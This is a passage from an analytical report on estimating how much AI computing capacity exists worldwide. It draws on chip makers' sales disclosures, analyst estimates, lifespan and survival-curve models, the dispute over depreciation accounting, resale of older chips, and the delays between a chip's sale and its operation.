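Broadcom's accounts are also becoming harder to use as it ships custom chips for more customers. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the company has started shipping OpenAI's first custom chip. In Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, chief executive Hock Tan describes growing shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, and of Google's TPUs for Anthropic. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue in the following quarter, more than in all of fiscal 2025. Attributing 5% of that revenue to the wrong customer would change the estimate for that quarter by about 90,000 TPU v7s, or 210,000 H100e.

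AMD reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors together. It has said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, including over $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI estimates AI chip revenue in other quarters from those two figures, product launches and AMD's statements about demand. For the second quarter of 2025, it estimates that AI chips made up 25 to 40% of AMD's data-centre revenue, a 1.6-fold range before accounting for uncertainty about prices. AMD supplied only about 5% of the capacity sold in late 2025, so even an error that large would have little effect on the world total.

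### Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon

On 5 February 2026 Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". The word could mean delivered or already running, and Amazon made the statement five weeks after the end of the year, so Epoch AI suggests a margin of perhaps 10%. Even so, the figure is far better than Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 million a month earlier. Epoch AI wrote in the notes to its January table that it was relatively confident the total exceeded 2 million.

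The earlier estimate relied on two large data centres that Amazon had built for Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that they held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to guess how many Amazon had installed elsewhere. One version of the calculation assumes that the two sites hold 70 to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic uses 60 to 90% of all Trainium2 chips, which gives a total of 1.9 million, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. If the count at the sites was right, they actually held nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips, close to the most that those two ranges allow. Epoch AI probably had the count at the sites about right and overestimated the number of chips elsewhere. The correction lowered the estimate by about 740,000 H100e.

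The number of other chips Amazon sold remains uncertain. Estimates for the older Trainium1 and Inferentia in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million, but these chips are weak, so the low and high estimates differ by only about 150,000 H100e. Epoch AI leaves out the newer Trainium3 because it found too little evidence, although Morgan Stanley had forecast production of about 180,000 in 2025.

Huawei discloses no usable volumes, and analysts disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, projected 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the stronger 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000 Ascend chips, though it may have meant only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and estimates 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs.

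That choice gives 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's numbers would give about 390,000, which is below the interval. The interval is therefore too narrow to cover the disagreement among the analysts it draws on, and Epoch AI describes its ranges for Huawei's unit counts as "relatively unprincipled" in its notes. The 910C's rated speed is also uncertain, because Huawei has not published an 8-bit figure and Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit figure. Limits on Chinese production determine how many chips Huawei could have made.

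Cambricon, by contrast, reported selling 117,436 units across all products in its annual report for 2025. Epoch AI has to subtract only the small "edge" chips, which go into devices outside data centres. These brought in 3.39 million yuan. At an estimated 471 yuan each, that is about 7,200 chips, which leaves roughly 110,000 for data centres. If the true edge price were half or double this estimate, the data-centre total would still be between 103,000 and 114,000.

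The estimate for Cambricon is uncertain because sources disagree about the speed of its main chip, the Siyuan 590. Epoch AI uses an 8-bit speed at which each chip counts as 0.26 H100e, which puts 2025 sales at about 29,000 H100e. Other reports give a 16-bit speed. If the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits, as is usual, each one would count as 0.35 H100e and the total would be about a third higher.

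The table separates what companies have stated from what Epoch AI has to supply.

| Maker | Stated by a company | Judged by the estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Compute revenue, remarks on the split, one count through October 2025 | Prices, exact split between chips |
| Google | Broadcom's AI chip revenue and the rough share of custom processors | Google's share, production cost, margin, mix of versions |
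| AMD | Data-centre revenue, a minimum for AI chips in 2024 | AI share in most quarters, prices, mix of chips |
| Amazon | 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by February 2026 | Timing, older and newer chips |
| Huawei | No usable volumes | Which analysts to believe, 8-bit speed |
| Cambricon | Units sold, revenue by segment | Number of edge chips, 8-bit speed |

In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) provides a rough outside check. It valued the market for AI processors at $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025, while the costs in Epoch AI's January table add up to about $51 billion for that quarter. This makes a large error in total spending unlikely, but Nvidia's published revenue probably makes up most of both figures, and neither is much help in estimating how many chips were bought.

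### Chips that the count leaves out

Epoch AI believes that the makers it omits account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. The makers it includes sold 20 million H100e through 2025, so the omitted makers could account for up to about 2.2 million H100e. That is more than the top of Epoch AI's range for Anthropic's use.

The evidence on individual companies suggests a much smaller number:

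- Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most of them were probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed.
- Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips and says little about them. Epoch AI judges that Meta and Microsoft each make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon.
- Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. It then wrote off $361 million of Gaudi stock in the middle of the year, so it probably fell well short. Even the full target would have been only about 1% of the world total.
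- Among the start-ups, Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025, and there is little public information about sales by Cerebras or SambaNova.

The 10% ceiling is a judgement. Epoch AI describes its research on most of these firms as limited and shallow. It also looked at supplies of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and argues that people would be talking about any other maker as large as AMD. That argument is reasonable for companies looking for customers, but weaker for a firm or government that makes chips for its own use and does not advertise them.

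### How fast sales are growing

Epoch AI has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. The earlier one fits a straight line to the logarithm of the capacity sold each quarter and finds growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), which means quarterly sales double every seven months. The newer one, from October 2026, is about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months.

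The estimates differ mostly because they cover different periods. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT had first driven up demand and the H100 was new, and the earlier estimate averages that surge with the slower growth before and after it. An older Epoch AI calculation, which covered only Nvidia chips, found that their total computing power had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019.

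The earlier estimate also has incomplete coverage, because its data include Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI expected this to have little effect, reasoning that the three companies made less than 10% of the chips at the time. But in its January table, they account for about a quarter of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024, or around a fifth after the correction to Amazon's numbers. If they had held a quarter of the market all along, adding them in 2024 would turn a true growth rate of about 2.9 into a measured 3.3. They probably held less in earlier years, so the distortion is smaller. The newer estimate avoids this problem by starting in 2024.

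Computing capacity grows faster than spending because each dollar buys more computing power over time. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue grew by about 84% a year between April 2024 and July 2026. Together, these rates imply that capacity multiplies by about 2.7 each year, which is near the newer estimate. The comparison is only partly independent because the performance figure uses the same chip prices as the sales model.

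Performance per dollar has improved in bursts. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Between chip generations, capacity can therefore grow only slightly faster than spending. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between generations, since Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin, its next generation, by July 2026.

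Estimates for quarters without data depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. Starting from 4 million H100e a quarter at the end of 2025, sales would reach 25 million a quarter two years later if they grew 2.5 times a year, and 44 million if they grew 3.3 times a year.

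## How long AI chips stay in service

Estimates of how long an AI chip lasts range from one year to more than nine, mostly because people measure different things. An engineer may mean the time until the chip fails permanently (its *failure lifespan*), and an investor the time until it is no longer profitable to run (its *economic lifespan*). An accountant means the number of years over which the company spreads the purchase price (its *accounting lifespan*). A chip leaves service at the end of its failure or economic lifespan, whichever comes first, regardless of its accounting lifespan.

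### Three lifespans and their survival curves

Some chips fail within months and others run for many years, so the share still working falls gradually with age. The Weibull curve, used in electronic-waste research, fits this pattern well. When its shape parameter k is 1, a working chip has the same risk of failing every year, whatever its age. A very high k is effectively a fixed cut-off, with all chips leaving service at about the same age.

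Under a fixed cut-off of five years, every chip in a cohort runs for five years and then retires. Under a Weibull curve with k = 2 and the same average life, 88% of the chips are still running after two years, 60% after four and 21% after seven.

Economic lifespan produces a steeper drop in the number of chips in service, because a fall in the price of computing affects every chip of a given type at once. The drop depends on the date rather than the age of the chips, so an H100 bought in 2023 and another bought in 2025 could become unprofitable in the same month. Owners with cheap electricity or less demanding work can keep using their chips longer.

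Fortune (2026) calls an asset obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital. This test suits investment decisions, but a count of working chips should leave out the purchase cost, because the owner has already paid it. Suppose a hypothetical $40,000 chip, written off over four years at about $1.14 an hour, rents for $1.00 an hour and costs 30 cents an hour to power and maintain. The investment fails Fortune's test, but the owner still gains 70 cents for every hour the chip runs. The owner retires the chip when its rent falls below 30 cents an hour, or when a newer chip that earns more needs its power supply.

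An estimator who uses a six-year depreciation schedule as a survival curve assumes that every chip leaves service at exactly six years. That is correct only if the owner uses the chip for as long as originally planned and nobody else runs it afterwards.

### Why lifespan hardly changes the world total

When sales multiply by G every year, chips more than L years old make up a share G^(−L) of all chips ever sold. If every chip leaves service at exactly L years, then

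share still in service = 1 − G^(−L)

If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent rate, the stock in service is 94% of everything ever sold when chips last three years and 99.6% when they last six. Doubling the lifespan therefore adds only about 6% to the stock. If sales are flat, the stock equals annual sales times the lifespan in years, so doubling the lifespan doubles the stock.

Real chips do not all leave at the same age. With a gradual curve, the share lost is an average over chips:

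share still in service = 1 − average of G^(−lifespan)

A chip that lasts one year adds 0.4 to this average, while one that lasts five years adds only 0.01, so the average depends mostly on early failures. The table shows the share of all chips ever sold still in service at G = 2.5.

| Average lifespan | Fixed cut-off | Weibull, k = 2 | Constant risk, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 93.6% | 86.2% | 73.3% |
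| 5 years | 99.0% | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 6 years | 99.6% | 95.5% | 84.6% |

If sales were flat, the three curves in each row would give the same stock. When sales grow fast, the shape of the curve matters more than the average lifespan, and the number of chips that fail in their first two years is more informative than the number that reach their sixth. Of the 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026, the table implies that 23 to 31 million are still in service. The low end assumes that chips fail at a constant rate and last only three years on average, which is harsher than most of the evidence below suggests.

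As newer chips are added, an older generation can become a tiny share of total capacity before most of its chips wear out. In Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's installed capacity, the share from Volta, the generation before the A100, fell from 96% at the start of 2020 to 2% at the end of 2024, although nearly three-quarters of peak Volta capacity was still running.

These findings would not hold if sales growth slowed for a long time. If sales grew by only 30% a year for long enough, 54% of all chips ever sold would still be in service with a three-year life, and 79% with a six-year life.

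### What large clusters show about failure

In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that failures had removed about 7% of installed Nvidia capacity, or 27% on pessimistic assumptions. In its main model, chip lifespans follow a bell-shaped distribution with an average of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so 91% of a cohort survives three years and 25% survives six. The 7% and 27% losses fit Epoch AI's published totals. If 3.9 million H100 equivalents remained after a 7% loss, buyers had acquired about 4.2 million. A 27% loss would leave 3.1 million, close to Epoch AI's rounded total of 3 million for an average life of three years.

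Nvidia's installed capacity was growing by a factor of 2.3 a year at the time. With smooth growth at that rate, losses would be about 3% if chips lasted five years on average and 16% if they lasted three, so 27% looks pessimistic even for the shorter lifespan. Epoch AI estimated the same growth rate whether it assumed an average lifespan of three years or nine.

The five-year average is a compromise between two clusters that gave very different results. One was Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processors, the type of chip that most AI chips descend from). Epoch AI took from research on Titan a figure of 2.9 years between failures per GPU. The other was the cluster on which Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model. Its 16,384 H100s had 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days:

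16,384 × 54 days ÷ 268 ≈ 3,300 days, or about nine years per failure

Epoch AI treats both figures as lower limits on lifespan, because a GPU often works again after a failure. The notes to its sales database later give a range of three to six years, but they refer to an earlier lifespan analysis, apparently this one, so the range adds little independent support.

The Titan figure of one failure every 2.9 years probably has little to do with how long the GPUs lasted. The machine accumulated about 112,000 years of GPU service over six years, so that rate would mean almost 39,000 failures. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,319 GPUs that Titan's operators had installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220, or 22%, had one of the two main types of failure, a memory error or a lost connection to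 the host processor. Very few of the later GPUs failed, so there was roughly one recorded failure for every 27 years of service. Repeated faults on the same GPU may explain much of the difference.

But 22% underestimates the share that would eventually have failed. The other 78% are *censored*, meaning their records end before any failure, sometimes because an operator had removed a working GPU. More than 30,000 GPUs passed through Titan's 18,688 positions, so the operators installed over 11,000 replacements, and the recorded failures account for well under half of those. Some of the working GPUs they removed would presumably have failed later.

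Min and colleagues also found that Titan's failures clustered at around three and a half years, with a second, later peak for memory errors. Both failure types were typical signs of faulty resistors on the circuit boards. The researchers excluded the GPUs installed from 2016 because these failed through different mechanisms, and combining the two batches would have been misleading. A single bad component can therefore shorten the life of a whole cohort, and a survival curve from one chip model may not accurately predict how long the next will last.

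Cooling also affected how long Titan's GPUs lasted. *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, finds that GPUs in the top cages of the cabinets had lower survival rates than those at the bottom, where the cold air came in. An owner who runs chips in an improvised or badly cooled building will probably lose more of them.

There is less evidence on newer chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures that put the H100's rate of memory errors at 3.2 times the A100's. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a cluster that contains both chips. Memory there was over 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware, so a higher rate of memory errors need not mean many more dead chips. Both findings concern errors, which can crash a program but leave the chip usable. Cui also estimates that larger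 systems would need 5 to 20% spare capacity to cope with GPU failures, but those spares still count as part of the stock of chips.

Summit, Titan's successor, ran more than 27,000 of Nvidia's V100s from 2018 to 2024. The blogger Goedecke looked for signs that its operators had bought a second full set and found none. This is weak evidence, since operators can replace GPUs gradually without announcing it, but if V100s typically lasted two or three years, Summit's operators would have needed to buy so many replacements that the purchases would be hard to miss. Goedecke also repeats an anonymous claim that an academic cluster lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years. No H100 can be that old yet, because Nvidia began shipping them in late 2022.

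### The dispute over accounting lives

Companies publish the useful lives they assign to their assets in their accounts. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, explains that a useful life is the period for which a company expects to use an asset. Two companies with different replacement plans can therefore correctly report different lives for the same server. This table gives lives in years, based on a comparison in The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*.

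| Company | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Microsoft | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Oracle | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Amazon | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Meta | – | – | 5.5 |

Amazon shortened its estimate of useful life for only some of its equipment, citing faster progress in AI. Around the same time, Meta lengthened its estimate for most servers and network equipment. This change lowered Meta's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Feeley (2026) in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*.

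In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of inflating their profits by understating depreciation. He estimated the understatement at about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, or $59 billion a year. 李 put the combined yearly depreciation of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at about $116 billion in June 2026 (*AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*). Burry believes that companies replace their hardware every two to three years. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia answered that its customers depreciate their chips over four to six years, based on how long they have seen the chips last and stay in use. Another critic, Jarc, told Fortune (2025) that the economic life is closer to one or two years, because Nvidia now releases new chips every year.

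Cooper is not persuaded that the long lives are unreasonable. He notes that a company that sets them too long must later raise its depreciation or report a loss when it retires equipment early. Amazon took about $920 million in charges on equipment it had decided to retire early. This is some of the best public evidence that owners sometimes remove hardware ahead of schedule, but it does not show how many chips were involved. Most of these schedules also cover servers and networking equipment in general, so they partly reflect experience with ordinary servers.

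The argument continued in November 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, replies that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough. Burry could also be right about profits while the chips keep running, so his argument alone would not justify removing them from a count of chips in service.

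At current growth, 90% of all chips ever sold would still be running even if every chip physically left service at two and a half years, the middle of Burry's range. Jarc's estimate would matter more if it described chips leaving service, since a two-year life would leave 84% running and a one-year life only 60%. But H100s were still in demand three years after their release. Jarc attributes this demand to AI companies using investors' money to sell computing below cost. If he is right, a funding squeeze could push many old chips out of service at the same time.

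### What older chips are still worth

Resale prices and rents indicate a chip's economic life better than company accounts do, because a buyer who pays for an old chip presumably expects to use it. In early 2025 Epoch AI found anecdotal evidence that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release. It assumed that prices fall 30% a year, which leaves 49% of the original price after two years. At that rate a chip would sell for 17% of its original price after five years, so its owner would usually have a reason to sell it rather than scrap it.

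Prices have not fallen steadily since then. Feeley reports that on 12 October 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said even an H100 was worth more than a year earlier because computing power was still scarce. He also expected Meta to keep using chips for a while after they were fully depreciated. Meta benefits from this view because it depreciates its servers over five and a half years, but its plans also determine what happens to one of the largest fleets of Nvidia chips. Rajgopal warns that few used AI chips are sold and that shortages and gluts can push prices far from their usual level.

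SiliconANGLE rejects a useful life of two to three years, arguing that chips bought for training will later be used for *inference*, the work of running finished models for users. This reuse seems likely as long as demand for inference exceeds the supply of new chips. It is less likely where electricity is the bottleneck, because a newer chip could do more work with the same power.

### A buyer who was cut off

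Suppose a company buys 100,000 H100e in one year and export controls then stop it from buying more. With no new chips to swamp the old ones, its estimated holdings (in H100e) differ widely between survival curves:

| Years since purchase | Fixed cut-off at 3 years | Fixed cut-off at 6 years | Weibull, average 5 years, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 97,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 88,000 |
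| 4 | 0 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 100,000 | 46,000 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 21,000 |

After four years, the estimator counts either all of the chips the company bought or none of them, depending on the chosen cut-off. The same choice changes the world total by about 6%. The laboratory in the earlier example has 20,000 A100s from 2021, equal to about 6,400 H100e. In 2026 it would be in the five-year row, and the Weibull curve would leave it with about 2,900 H100e.

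Cloud providers often retire working chips to make room for newer ones. A company that cannot get new chips has no such reason to retire its old ones and will probably run them until they break. The failure curve is therefore the better guide to its holdings, and the replacement cycles of American cloud companies are of little use in estimating them.

The safe way to set an upper bound on the compute such an actor could have is to assume that no chips have failed. This bound becomes looser each year. If the Weibull curve above is correct, the bound is 14% too high after two years and 2.2 times the true value after five.

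### Repairs without the manufacturer

A buyer who obtained chips illegally, or who lost access to them through later rules, may be unable to get repairs and spare parts from the manufacturer. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM as reporting failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. Without any repairs, those rates would leave 54 to 78% of the equipment running after one year and 16 to 48% after three.

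Actual losses would be much smaller, because local technicians can replace many parts and take others from dead machines. If only a tenth of IBM's failures required the manufacturer to fix, the owner would lose about 2 to 6% of its chips a year, and after five years would have 11 to 26% fewer than an owner with full support. The one-tenth share is invented, and the result depends heavily on it.

Lack of software support should matter less, because an owner can keep using the last software version that works on its chips. New models may run badly on that version or need extra engineering. Overall, missing support probably raises the failure rate somewhat. But an owner cut off from support has more reason to keep repairing chips that a cloud company would discard, so its chips could still stay in service longer than average.

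### Where retired chips go

An owner who retires a chip can scrap, store or sell it. Only scrapping removes its capacity for good. A stored chip can return to service, so an estimate of the most compute an actor could use at short notice should include it. A resold chip may go to an owner who reports nothing.

Little public data shows how retired AI chips divide between these outcomes. Epoch AI notes that clusters going offline are harder to track than new ones starting up, and that it has probably counted some second-hand chips twice. A high resale value in a company's accounts may be a sign that it plans to sell its servers because, as Cooper explains, a company that plans to sell them after three years should deduct the expected resale value before it calculates depreciation. A low resale value would not rule out sales, since owners can change their minds when prices rise.

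Growth in capacity limits the share of chips that can be second-hand. Epoch AI reasons that if the average GPU stays in its first data centre for three years and capacity grows 2.3 times a year, second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth (1 ÷ 2.3³) of the cumulative total. Recorded sales also suggest a small share, since the 1.6 million H100e sold by the end of 2023 are 5% of everything sold by mid-2026.

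Such a small share of the world total can still be large for the actors who do not report. Suppose, again with invented shares, that known owners bought 70% of those 1.6 million H100e, have retired half of them and sold a quarter of the retired chips to non-reporting actors. They would have transferred 140,000 H100e, which is less than half a percent of the world total but about a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all AI compute smuggled into China through 2025.

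The supply of old chips will also grow as fast as sales did three years earlier. Ignoring failures, chips at least three years old will total about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2026, 6.7 million at the end of 2027 and about 20 million at the end of 2028. If known owners sold a tenth of the 2028 total to buyers who do not report their compute, those buyers would gain 2 million H100e, more than the upper end of Epoch AI's range for compute smuggled through 2025, which is 1.6 million.

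## From chips sold to chips in AI use

Some working chips are not being used for AI. They may be in storage until a data centre has power for them, or in gaming computers whose owners have never run an AI model on them. The correction for unused chips is very small for H100s in cloud data centres but very large for gaming cards.

*Penetration* can mean the share of hardware that does AI work or the share of possible owners who have any AI chips. The second measure offers a way to estimate the stock without sales records.

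### Penetration as a multiplier

Sales figures often cover a broad class of hardware, such as servers, workstations or gaming cards. To get from the class to its AI capacity, the estimator multiplies:

AI capacity = units in service × share doing AI work × H100e per unit

As an invented example, if 1% of 300 million gaming cards regularly run AI models, and those cards average 0.05 H100e each, they total 150,000 H100e. A share of 2% would give 300,000, and a share of 0.5% would give 75,000. An error of one percentage point can therefore double the estimate, whereas the same error for a class of chips where 98% of units do AI work would change that class's estimate by about 1%.

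The cards used for AI are probably faster than average and have more memory, because people who want to run models buy cards like that. If the 1% averaged 0.2 H100e each, they would total 600,000 H100e.

Dedicated AI chips are mostly used for AI, since few people would pay tens of thousands of dollars for an H100 to do something that a cheaper processor does well. Some run scientific simulations and others are spares, but if 3% of them did no AI work, ignoring this would overstate AI capacity by about 3%, which is less than the uncertainty in the price of an H100. How busy a chip is from hour to hour is a separate question that matters for estimates based on workloads.

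### Counting owners instead of sales

The other use of penetration starts from the possible owners:

stock = number of possible owners × share who own AI chips × chips per owner

Imagine a country with 20,000 firms large enough to run their own AI servers. A survey of 500 finds 25 owners, or 5%, with an average of 200 chips each:

20,000 × 5% × 200 = 200,000 chips

With only 25 owners in the sample, sampling error alone gives the share a 90% interval of about 3.4% to 6.6%, so the total could be anywhere from 136,000 to 264,000 chips. Wrong answers can cause a larger error. If 2% of the firms without chips say they have some, perhaps because they rent them from a cloud provider, the true share is about 3% and the true total about 122,000, so the survey's estimate is more than 60% too high. The same rate of wrong answers would hardly matter in a survey of something that 90% of firms own, because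 few firms would be left to give them.

The average number of chips per owner is even less reliable when holdings are very unequal. If one of the thousand owners has 100,000 chips and the rest have 200 each, the true total is about 300,000. A survey of 500 firms has a 1 in 40 chance of including the large owner. The estimated total is 200,000 if the survey misses that firm and about 4.2 million if it includes it, because the average then rises to about 4,200 chips per owner.

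This route therefore works best for many small, similar owners, with large owners counted individually. It needs no chip prices or revenue figures, so it can serve as an independent check on an estimate from sales.

### Gaming cards and pooled computing

The pool of hardware that could be used for AI is very large if it includes consumer graphics cards. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT was released, mostly for video games. If 1% of one year's output went to AI work, that would be about a million cards.

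Epoch AI leaves out gaming cards because it counts only Nvidia's flagship AI chips. Its methodology gives some reason to think the omission is small. Training and large-scale commercial inference need servers, and Nvidia's data-centre division, which sells all of the company's mainstream AI chips, has brought in more than 80% of Nvidia's revenue since 2024. Including gaming cards would also mean multiplying a huge number of cards by the small share used for AI, which nobody has measured well.

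Revenue gives a rough idea of how much capacity the count could miss. If the data-centre division earns over 80% of Nvidia's revenue, the rest of the company earns less than a quarter as much as that division. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of this other revenue came from hardware used for AI, and that this hardware provided four times as much rated speed per dollar as data-centre chips. The missing capacity would then be up to 5% of Nvidia's data-centre capacity, or around 600,000 H100e at the end of 2025. That would barely change the world total, but it is about as much as xAI uses.

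The omission matters most if somebody pools the cards of many small owners. A project that recruited a million gamers, each with a card worth 0.2 H100e, would have a nominal 200,000 H100e. If the cards were available half the time and slow connections wasted half of what remained, it would have the equivalent of 50,000. Home internet connections are far slower than those inside a data centre, so such a pool would be better at running many copies of a small model than at training a large one.

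A calculation from AI chip sales would miss the entire pool. The cards might be years old, their sellers recorded them as gaming hardware, and no single owner would have enough to attract attention. The organiser could triple the pool in a few months without anyone buying a new card. The calculation would also miss a company that filled its own racks with gaming cards, although a large order might be easier to notice.

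### A working model of servers in use

Energy researchers have long had to estimate the number of machines running from the number sold. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024), prepared for Congress, used shipment records to estimate data-centre electricity use back to 2014. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) updated the laboratory's model with newer data on AI hardware.

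The model starts with data from the market research firm IDC on shipments of servers and *accelerators* (GPUs and custom AI processors). It assigns GPUs to servers that hold two, four or eight of them, and custom chips to servers that hold an average of six before 2026 and five afterwards. This converts the just over 7 million accelerators shipped in 2024 into slightly more than 1.5 million accelerated servers. The model then adds up past years' shipments, assuming an average lifetime of five years for accelerated servers and, since 2023, 5.7 years for other servers.

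The result for 2024 is 30.9 million servers in American data centres, of which 4.2 million, or about 14%, have accelerators. The researchers derive that share from chip shipments, which is safer than assuming it. They also include some AI servers that have only ordinary processors, using a ratio based on data from another research firm, Omdia.

Shortening the assumed lifetime of accelerated servers from five years to four reduces the number of AI servers in 2030 from nearly 19 million to 16 million, about 16%. Lifespan affects the world total in H100e much less, because capacity grows faster than the number of servers. Shipments of accelerated servers grow by only about 20% a year in the forecast, but each new generation of chips is faster.

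The server count is hard to convert into H100e. At the 2024 average of about 4.6 accelerators per server, the 4.2 million servers in the United States at the end of 2024 would contain about 19 million accelerators, nearly as many as the roughly 20 million AI chips that designers had shipped worldwide by the end of 2025. Older servers probably contained fewer, but even half that average would give about 10 million. Either IDC's class includes many weaker processors that a count of flagship AI chips leaves out, or at least one of the counts is badly wrong.

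Location may explain part of the gap. Smith and colleagues assign every custom AI chip to the United States because they have no data on how many are elsewhere. They also found that reported GPU shipments for 2023 and 2024 were lower than in the earlier report, so even figures for past years can change. They want to estimate electricity use, and an error in the number of weak chips matters less for that than for a count of owners.

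### The wait before a chip is switched on

The laboratory defines its installed base as servers that are switched on, but it appears to count them from the year they ship. A chip may wait in the seller's inventory, at the factory that builds it into a server, or in transit. Once it arrives, the buyer needs a finished building with cooling and enough electricity to run it. Transport usually takes days or weeks, but an unfinished building or a late grid connection can delay thousands of chips for months.

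When sales multiply by G every year and each chip waits d years, the chips now running are those sold up to d years ago:

share in operation = G^(−d)

With sales growing 2.5 times a year and a six-month delay between sale and operation, the share of sold chips in operation is 2.5^(−0.5), or 63%. Buyers have paid for the other 37% but are not yet running them. Recorded sales give almost the same share. The chips in operation in mid-2026 would be the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or 65% of the 31 million sold by mid-2026.

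| Delay | Sales grow 1.3 times a year | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| 6 months | 88% | 63% | 58% |
| 12 months | 77% | 40% | 33% |

The last column is close to conditions in 2025, when the world stock tripled, according to Epoch AI. Fast growth makes retirement matter less and delay matter more, because a larger share of all chips is new. At 2.5-fold growth, a six-month delay removes six times as much from the operating stock as retirement does under the Weibull curve with a five-year average life.

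An average delay can mislead, as an average lifespan can. If half the chips start immediately and half wait a year, the average delay is still six months, but 70% of the chips are running.

There is little public evidence on how long chips take to go from sale to use, partly because sales figures count chips at different stages. Epoch AI generally tries to count delivered chips, but its TPU figures count chips that Broadcom has manufactured, and it warns that Google may not use them right away. Morgan Stanley's Trainium forecasts were based on allocations of advanced packaging capacity, which happen even earlier.

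Amazon's chips should be a good test because there are separate estimates of chips delivered and chips online. Epoch AI's rough timeline has 300,000 Trainium2 chips delivered in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025, a total of 750,000 by mid-2025. Epoch AI also estimates that about 750,000 were online by then at the two large sites Amazon built for Anthropic. Both estimates can be right only if Amazon put every chip into use as soon as it was delivered and had none at other sites, which is hard to believe.

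Construction can also fall behind schedule. Amazon planned to have 1 million Trainium2 chips at its site in New Carlisle, Indiana, by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 714,000 were there in late December.

An estimate of current capacity should exclude waiting chips because they cannot train a model today, but an upper bound on next year's capacity should include them because their owner may be able to run them within months. Waiting chips should be counted in both the total and the deductions or in neither. If an estimator subtracts only a cloud company's running chips from a total of delivered chips, the remainder will include the chips in that company's warehouse.

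### What the H100-equivalent misses

Two stocks of equal size in H100e can differ greatly in what they can do, because the unit measures only arithmetic. A chip also has to move data between its memory and its processor, and the slower of the two limits its speed:

tasks per second = the smaller of (arithmetic speed ÷ arithmetic per task) and (memory speed ÷ memory traffic per task)

A model's chips must read its parameters and the stored conversation from memory to produce each new token (a word or part of one). They often do little arithmetic on each piece of data, so a fast processor is idle much of the time while it waits for data. Training processes many tokens for each read of the parameters, so arithmetic speed usually matters more.

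An example with invented numbers shows how much this can change a comparison. Each second, chip A can do 100 units of arithmetic and 20 units of memory traffic, while chip B can do 15 units of arithmetic and 24 of memory traffic. A training task needs 10 units of arithmetic and 1 of memory traffic, so A completes 10 a second and B completes 1.5. A user request needs 1 unit of arithmetic and 2 of memory traffic, so A completes 10 a second and B completes 12. B is therefore worth 15% of A for training and 120% of A for user requests.

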